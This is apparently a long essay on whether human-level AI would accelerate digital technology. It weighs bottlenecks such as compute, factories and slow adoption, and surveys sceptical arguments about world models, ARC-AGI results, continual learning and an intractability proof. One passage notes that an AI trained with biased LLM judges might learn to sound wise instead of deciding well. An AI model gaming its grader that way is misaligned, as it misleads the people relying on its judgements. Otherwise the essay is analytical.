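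AI can also draw engineering effort away from other kinds of computing. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions often need very precise arithmetic, with 64 binary digits for each number, while AI works well with far fewer. Nvidia's B300 processor has only about a thirtieth of the 64-bit speed of its predecessor, the B200, because Nvidia used the space on the chip for the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs. The B300 is therefore less suited to such simulations, which is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

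There is less evidence that AI deprives other technologies of capital. Heavy borrowing could raise interest rates for everyone, and money invested in data centres cannot also fund other projects. But nobody can observe the projects that would have gone ahead without the boom, and some of the money would probably not have gone into technology.

### If nobody builds AGI

AI and digital technology drive each other. Chips, web text and software tools made modern AI possible, and investment in AI now funds new hardware, which AI also helps to design. This weakens the claim that AI is the source of all digital progress. AGI could still drive digital technology, though, because a technology can speed up others that it depends on. Steam engines, for example, burned coal and also helped to mine it by pumping water out of the mines.

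AI companies could keep buying hardware without building AGI, and even if they stopped, some of the infrastructure from the boom would survive. Telephone and internet companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but the cables later carried cheap internet traffic for decades.

AI hardware would leave less of lasting use than fibre. Servers account for 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre, and at the current rate of improvement, chip performance per dollar doubles within 1.7 years. Chips bought in 2026 will be expensive to run compared with newer ones long before fibre of the same age wears out. Memory factories, packaging methods, power lines and faster links between chips would stay useful for longer, and other technologies could use them at lower prices once AI companies stopped bidding for them.

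## What could hold technology back even with human-level AI?

A shortage of factories, power lines and chips could hold technology back even after someone has built AGI. If AGI cost less to run than a human engineer and any company could use it, skilled mental labour would be plentiful, but companies would still need compute for experiments, factories for new products and customers willing to change how they work.

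### When extra researchers stop helping

Economists often use an equation with a "constant elasticity of substitution" to describe how easily one input can replace another. For research that depends equally on compute and labour, it is:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily each can replace the other. If ρ is 1, extra labour can fully make up for missing compute. The lower ρ is, the more output depends on the scarcer input.

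Suppose K, L and output all start at 1, and AGI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. If ρ is −1, the bracket is ½ + 1/200 = 0.505, and raising it to the power −1 gives an output of about 2. If ρ is 0.5, the bracket is ½ + 5 = 5.5, and squaring it gives an output of about 30.

| ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
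| −0.2 | 6 | 32 |
| 0 (the square root of K × L) | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 50 | No limit |

When ρ is below zero, output has a ceiling that rises in proportion to compute, so a laboratory can keep raising it by buying more chips. Cotra's estimate of how much labour AI has added at Anthropic used the square root, which is the borderline case where ρ is zero.

A laboratory might not even be able to keep K constant, because AI researchers run on chips too. If the total number of chips is fixed, each extra AI researcher leaves fewer for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute that runs AI researchers as a possible bottleneck, along with compute for experiments, compute for training and human labour.

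### Estimates from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The easier it is to substitute one for the other, the more companies should have responded by buying extra compute per employee.

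They estimated an elasticity, σ (sigma), which is related to ρ by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, adding labour can raise output without limit. Their first method gave a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. With the equal weights of the example above, 100 times the labour would raise output about 35-fold.

Their second method counted experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best ones, and each such test takes more compute as the best models grow. This method gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

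The methods disagree because they price the same spending differently, either per unit of compute or per near-frontier experiment. Wages fell as a share of companies' costs even though the price of compute was falling, so companies must have bought much more compute, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour. But the best models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments because staff could not replace them.

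The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. They call their robustness results qualitatively similar, but that overstates the similarity, because this result no longer shows that labour can easily replace compute.

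If σ is below 1, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion unless ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu think ideas are unlikely to become easier to find, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AGI. The question was still open more than a year later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves the study of experimental compute shortages to future research.

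### Factories and slow experiments

In other fields, the scarce input may be a factory or a laboratory instead of compute. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another six to manufacture and test. If an AGI designed it instantly, the project would still take six months, making it only four times as fast. If the first samples had a fault, the designers would have to wait for the factory again.

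Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the chip example, AI is infinitely productive at three-quarters of the work, but the factory still limits the gain to a factor of four. Designers could weaken that bottleneck by using simulations to catch faults before manufacture.

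Some research also has to happen in sequence. Even a thousand engineers cannot correct a prototype's faults before anyone has tested it. Yet in the usual economic models, enough researchers working at once can produce any speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters also need to know how quickly technology improves our ability to use large amounts of research effort at once. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual forecasts of its timing incomplete.

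Technological progress also depends on turning ideas into equipment. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of the growth in labour productivity over the period it studied to workers having more capital, such as machines and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge, and research accounted for a smaller part.

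AGI might design a better data centre quickly, but builders would still have to construct it and connect it to the grid. The AI industry's plans show how much building this can involve. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power systems and specialised chips from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. That is a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

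### The apple-picking model

Even with enough equipment, AI could run out of easy discoveries. Cunningham (2026) observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. Early spending on agents therefore solves many problems, but further spending soon achieves very little.

Cunningham's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) works out what this means for the pace of research. Agents quickly make the advances within their reach. Once another dollar spent on agents would achieve no more than a dollar spent on people, the company goes back to investing in people. A more capable generation of agents brings further advances within reach, and the process repeats. Each generation produces a one-time jump in progress, whereas most other models of AI research predict a lasting increase in the speed of progress.

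The race to train NanoGPT fastest shows the difference between hard-to-find and easy-to-find ideas. Muon, a training method people developed in 2024, cut the training time by 21%. Two contributions from AI agents saved only about 1% each, by using faster library code and combining two operations on the processor. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on a similar problem. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

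It is hard to tell from the overall pace of progress whether the model is right. Companies release new AI models so often that a series of jumps could look like smooth acceleration. People also keep making discoveries that give agents new easy improvements to make.

The model describes the agents of early 2026 better than it establishes a limit on AGI. It assumes that people can reach apples that agents cannot, but an AGI could, by definition, reach nearly all of them. Ideas would still get harder to find, as they do for people. The Riemann proof also suggests that newer AI models can reach some very high branches, at least in mathematics.

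### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out a general theory of what slows technology down. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to treating AGI as a milestone, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI itself improves very quickly.

They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that its effects will depend on how people and institutions use it. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they count electricity and the internet as normal. Progress passes through several stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

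| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | LLMs | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

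Narayanan and Kapoor compare games with cars to show how safety can slow product development. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from experience, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road. Companies also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, which AI may have to learn separately in each one.

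They also deny that Sutton's lesson about general methods applies to products. Social media recommendation systems use general learning methods but also contain around a million lines of hand-written code. This example has become weaker since 2025 because coding agents can now write much of that code.

Electricity is their main example of slow adaptation. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Installing it in existing factories brought little gain. Productivity rose once owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained them.

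The essay also warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. About 40% of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan's slides put AI's share of working hours at only 0.5–3.5%, which would raise labour productivity by about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users ran one on any given day.

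These limits are mostly outside the AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it could not remove them by improving its own design. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient and help people adopt AI well, and they worry less about how quickly AI companies improve their models.

They also accept that the whole theory may be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gave that exception more prominence, telling a conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled makes the exception more important, though it does not amount to a discontinuity.

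*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. That would weaken the limits that come from unwritten knowledge and the need for training, but it would do less about laws, liability and customers who don't want to change.

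People may also choose to keep some limits. In a 2026 post, Narayanan predicted that AI would take over any work people could specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-define work between tasks. AGI could presumably do much of that too, but Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it lets people check what AI is doing. A company that required human approval for every major change to its network would improve the network more slowly, however capable its AI was.

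### AI and the US economy

Slow adoption should show up as weak productivity growth. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity, which is output for given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of tasks AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those that companies would find it profitable to automate within the decade (about 23%), and the resulting cut in the cost of each task (about 15%).

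Acemoglu based his estimate on the AI tools of the time, before agents could do long tasks. The estimate also largely leaves out AI's possible effect on research productivity, which matters most to promoters of AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately looked no further than ten years ahead and doubted longer-term forecasts of that effect.

National statistics have not shown a large gain since then. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but most companies use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion. Labour productivity had been growing by roughly 2.5%, but CSIS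 found no technology boom after adjusting for how intensively companies were using their existing resources.

This does not confirm Acemoglu's number. A gain of 0.7% over ten years is about 0.07 points a year, which is far too small to detect in national data. An effect several times as large could also be hard to see after only two years.

AI has had a clearer effect through spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the US economy would be without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards GDP.

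| Furman's estimate for late 2026 | Effect on US GDP | Effect on unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction and equipment | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| The same, plus the rise in share prices | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

Furman stresses that this is only one model. It covers the demand that AI creates but not any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The estimates therefore have little bearing on whether AGI would invent better technology.

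His figures do give some reason to worry that AI is displacing other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22% in a year. Extra demand from AI tends to raise interest rates, which could explain part of the decline, but other causes may matter more.

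### Ways around the limits

Software, algorithms and encryption need no new factories, and developers can test many improvements within minutes, so these fields should gain more from AGI than chips or power systems would. But digital work still depends on hardware, and a shortage of computers for training LLMs may be the main limit on AI research.

AGI might also make better use of scarce resources. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) argues that this depends on how much structure a problem has. If each possible answer is an independent random draw, as with the combination of a safe, failed attempts give no clue about where to look next, so intelligence cannot replace testing. But if similar designs tend to perform similarly, a good researcher can learn from a few tests and skip most of the rest. Most engineering problems have at least some of this structure.

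One way to exploit that structure is to run small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from tests with a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand times as many. Suppose AGI needed only a tenth of the compute that people do to learn the same amount. In the example with ρ at −1, this would be like having ten times as much compute. Increasing labour 100-fold would then raise output 18-fold instead of twofold.

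Slow adoption may limit digital technology less than it limits the wider economy. AGI could speed up chip design even if hospitals and law firms didn't adopt it. Chip designers would still have to use it, but technology companies such as OpenAI have been among the quickest to adopt AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds mixed evidence on AI adoption. People have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, but the economic gains have yet to appear. This could mean that adoption is actually slow, or that companies are still reorganising and will benefit later.

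Users still have to install whatever the AI develops. People can adopt technology faster when they have an urgent reason, as with the switch to post-quantum encryption, but few new technologies are that urgent.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat bottlenecks as problems to solve. In medicine, for example, they say AI might find drugs quickly but clinical trials would still take years. They ask whether computer simulations and better regulation could speed up testing, a question some sceptics don't consider. The same question applies to chips, power connections and security updates.

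### Speed, scale and direction

The philosopher Dan Williams considers how much such arguments can prove in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He discusses the belief that AI will soon automate its own development, become far more capable than people and transform the world shortly afterwards. Each part of this belief is a prediction about the direction, speed and scale of change.

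Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. They doubt that the largest transformation in history will happen within a few years, partly because such extreme predictions need very strong evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against the prediction, and he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and change more gradual than believers expect.

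Most of the limits on AGI fit his description. In the equation for research output, extra labour never reduces output, whatever the value of ρ. Even the twofold gain at ρ = −1 would be valuable if it doubled the pace of chip research, but it would fall far short of the transformation that Hassabis predicts.

Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. He argues that AI could slow it further if everyone used similar models and so pursued similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will harm companies that rely on AI for research. The surge in discovered vulnerabilities and the proofs of 2026 count against his argument in fields where computers can check the results, but they are weaker evidence about fields where progress depends on someone trying an unfashionable idea.

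## Why do sceptics think human-level AI is so hard to build?

Many sceptics doubt that anyone will build AGI soon enough for its effects on other technologies to matter. The strongest objection is that AGI is impossible, at least on a computer. A weaker one is that AGI is possible but present methods, above all training LLMs, will not reach it. The weakest is that present methods might reach it, but much later than promoters expect.

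Sceptics variously claim that AGI is impossible, that present methods are inadequate, or that it will take a long time to build, and each claim needs different evidence. Only an argument from mathematics or physics could show that AGI is impossible, and a single working AGI would refute that claim. If present methods are inadequate, AI systems should continue to lack particular abilities however much companies spend. AGI could take a long time to build even if no ability is permanently out of reach.

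### Easy things are hard

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to become good at perception and movement, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Deliberate reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

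Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, built on this idea. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies that make researchers overconfident:

1. **Narrow intelligence leads step by step to general intelligence.** People called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step towards general AI. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
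2. **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but charades, which children play, was far harder for the AI of the time.
3. **A program has the ability its name suggests.** Drew McDermott, who later criticised Kurzweil's forecasts, warned in 1976 against naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it understood anything.
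4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Most AI research assumes that a mind can do without a body, whereas some psychologists think the body is essential to thought.

Mitchell concludes that people underestimate the work involved in building AGI, which mainly supports the claim that it will take longer than they expect. None of this implies that AGI is impossible.

Mitchell's case against the first fallacy, that progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence, is now somewhat weaker. One of her examples was the description of GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. Later LLMs trained on the same principle can write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, so in hindsight the description was reasonable. The fourth fallacy is to assume that intelligence doesn't depend on a body, but AI without a body has done research in mathematics. Her warning about the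 third, using names that overstate what AI systems can do or what tests measure, is still useful, since a high score on a test with "AGI" in its name does not show that a system is an AGI.

### Humanity's First Exam

The second fallacy is the easiest to test. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

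The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 86%. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get 16 in a row right only about 85% of the time.

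People are not perfectly reliable either. On the original questions in the final test, individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. The selection of questions favoured people, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 failed it and at least three of four people solved it. Nobody asked the raters for 16 answers in a row, but if their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Human mistakes are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but 86% is not obviously worse than human performance.

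The kinds of mistakes the models made support Moravec more clearly. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of their wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Among the questions the researchers first considered, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and following procedures, while the models did the reverse. People often failed at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

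Extra reasoning does little for vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. A model that has misread a picture apparently gains little from reasoning about it for longer.

However, the weakness is shrinking fast. GPT-6 Astra, from September, was reliable on 73.9% of the vision families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, on 90.2%. Most failures also look more like lapses than missing abilities, because when a leading model made any mistake in a family, it usually got only one of the four questions wrong.

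More worryingly, models sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though a crucial detail had changed. Mitchell warned about this kind of shortcut, in which a system learns to associate a question with an answer without learning why the answer is right. People do this too, as when three of four raters named a real treaty in response to a question about an event that never happened.

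The exam tests seeing but not moving, so it covers only half of Moravec's paradox. For digital technology, seeing matters more than moving. An AI that designs chips has to read diagrams correctly but doesn't have to walk, although one running a chip factory without human help would need robots.

### World models

Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, also set out a technical objection to LLMs in a 2022 paper. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model of its surroundings that it can use to predict the effects of its actions. A child who has knocked over a few cups can predict what will happen if she pushes another. In LeCun's view, learning to predict text does not provide such a model.

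The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a related argument about interventions. A system that has learned only that umbrellas and rain go together might predict rain when it detects umbrellas. It also needs to be able to predict that handing out umbrellas would not make it rain.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, treats both as arguments about what a system can learn. Large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is whether training on text would ever produce a good world model. This doubt applies to present methods, and LeCun himself wants to build AI on other principles.

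To test for a world model, researchers can put a system in an environment it has never seen, give it no instructions and see whether it learns to predict the effects of its actions. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does roughly this, although its designers had a broader purpose.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns something new. He objects to measuring it by skill alone because a system can become skilled by practising a task millions of times. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

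The first two versions of the test consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games instead. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. People can solve all the games.

At first the leading models failed almost completely. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

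| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from a change in the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Chollet accepts settings of this kind if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's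 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, so 62.7% is the fairer measure of how far Astra met the test designers' original aim, and even that is a huge improvement in a few months.

Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had recorded how many actions about 500 members of the public needed. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning more efficiently than AI. People still use far less energy. A person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while a full test of Astra cost about $19,000.

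Astra's notes are directly relevant to LeCun's objection. It recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which actions to take in what order, in a shorthand it had invented. In a separate experiment, it could also write and run programs. It wrote one program to find routes through a maze with guards and moving patrols, others to handle combat and track the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. This is a working world model, though of a very simple world. LeCun could reply that Astra's training went well beyond text, and that a game with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen.

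Smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize announced that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25% and that anyone can run the winning programs offline.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. Sceptics can fairly say that the hard part has yet to come. But Chollet's tests precisely defined an ability that LLMs supposedly lacked, and the best models went from near zero to beating the typical person in about six months. A low score on a new test is therefore not enough to show that present methods cannot supply some missing ability.

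### Continual learning

People who expect AGI soon also think current AI lacks something. Hassabis has named continual learning, long-term planning, consistency and the ability to pose deep new questions. Humanity's First Exam tests consistency. Researchers could test long-term planning by giving an agent a months-long project and checking whether its early decisions still make sense at the end.

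Continual learning means learning from experience after training. The numbers inside an LLM normally stay fixed once a company releases it. The model can use new information during a task, but it does not retain that information afterwards unless someone saves it in notes. A human engineer, by contrast, gradually learns which colleagues to ask and which parts of an old program break easily. Changing an LLM's numbers after every task is risky because training a neural network on something new can erase what it learned before.

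A good test would give an AI a job in an unfamiliar company for several months. To pass, the AI would have to make fewer mistakes in the third month than in the first, without being retrained or getting worse at its older skills. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which suggests that it would have failed.

Notes may be a partial substitute. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes getting much better results from GPT-5.6 Sol by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. So some of what looked like a missing ability was a fault in how people had connected the model to the game.

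This is memory within a single task, which is much easier than memory over a career. Notes also work best for facts that someone can write down, and experienced engineers know a lot that they would struggle to put into words. But companies now release new models every few months, and each new model can learn from the work of earlier ones. Continual learning is still a serious gap if AGI means matching people at nearly everything, though frequent retraining and good notes might be enough if the aim is only to speed up chip design or programming.

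### Answers that computers can't check

A sceptic can argue that the skills AI gains by training on answers a computer can check will not extend to judgements whose quality nobody can measure quickly. If so, AI's success in mathematics would be weak evidence that it could run a research department.

Fast feedback also helps after training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year's competition. In this loop, a system repeatedly improves its answer to a puzzle using feedback on how well it is doing. Many decisions at work provide no such feedback. A company choosing between three designs for its next family of chips may learn after three years whether the chosen design sold well, but it will never learn how the other two would have done. An AI practising on such decisions would wait three years for each result,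 and even then could not be sure whether it had chosen the best design.

People or other AI systems can grade an AI's work during training, but people are slow and expensive, and AI graders have biases of their own. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite research in which LLM judges preferred longer answers and gave too much weight to citations and formatting. An AI trained with such a judge might learn to sound wise instead of making good decisions.

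A more promising answer is that skills transfer. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player the goal and rewards are rare, so Astra had to choose what to try. People also develop judgement from limited feedback, so learning from few examples is possible. But a game still has a definite ending, and training on many other problems with definite answers may have prepared Astra for it.

Evidence from real work gives the sceptics some support. METR found weaker results on tasks that need judgement, and maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed automatic tests. Humanity's First Exam weakly suggests the same pattern. The best score for reliability was 88.9% in reasoning and language, compared with 98.3% in mathematics and procedures. However, the lower score represents 16 of only 18 families of questions. These questions also have correct answers, which makes them a poor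 test of judgement.

This objection has held up better than those about world models and learning efficiency, partly because it is harder to test. If researchers had a quick and accurate measure of good judgement, companies could train AI on it. The objection weakens the claim that AGI is near more than the claim that AI can drive digital technology, where results are often easy to check.

### A proof that AGI is intractable

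Some sceptics argue from principle instead of pointing to missing abilities. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can build human-like or human-level AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation and that a suitable program exists, but they claim that finding it is intractable, which means that the time required grows astronomically as the problem gets larger.

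They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is their number.
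- **B_s** is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
- **n** measures how complex the situations are.
- **ε(n)** (epsilon) is a margin above chance. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly.

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. If ten behaviours are possible and two of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Dr Ingenia only has to do slightly better than that, and her method doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this easy version of the problem is intractable.

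Their proof uses another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that pair a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the digit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this is intractable. The argument then runs:

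1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance instead of examples of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples.
4. If the program does better than chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, no good program exists.
5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nothing can do that, she cannot have such a method.

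In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies the error in the second step. He points out that Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it would work on any examples a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of cryptographic functions, which is designed to be unpredictable. A method could learn how people talk without being able to break codes.

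The proof does not use the fact that human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules, so a method for learning their moves can ignore most imaginable moves.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct label for a photograph" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would show that learning to classify these images is intractable. But AlexNet learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

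He sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically before a proof could refer to it. They could instead show that some important part of it is unlearnable, but the obvious candidates are unconvincing. For instance, nobody could predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret key, but no one would expect an AGI to do so. A new proof would also have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit the problem. AlexNet's design made it especially good at learning from natural images, and another design might suit human behaviour equally well.

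Guerzhoy's reply is convincing. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already believed, but not that human behaviour is among the things no fast method can learn. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved that a fast method can learn human behaviour either.

Even a repaired proof might not apply to the kind of AGI that matters for technology. Van Rooij and colleagues define success as doing what a person might do. A machine that designed chips better than any person, in ways no person would think of, could fail their test and still transform the industry.

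Guerzhoy's later survey sorts arguments against LLMs into five kinds: that human-level language is impossible to compute, takes too long to compute, is impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, is too complex for an LLM to represent, or is not a computation at all. He finds that a surprising number are ultimately about learning. Anyone who argues that human-level AI is intractable also has to explain how human intelligence arose. If no physical process could produce it in a realistic time, human evolution must have been an almost unbelievable stroke of luck.

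### Complex systems

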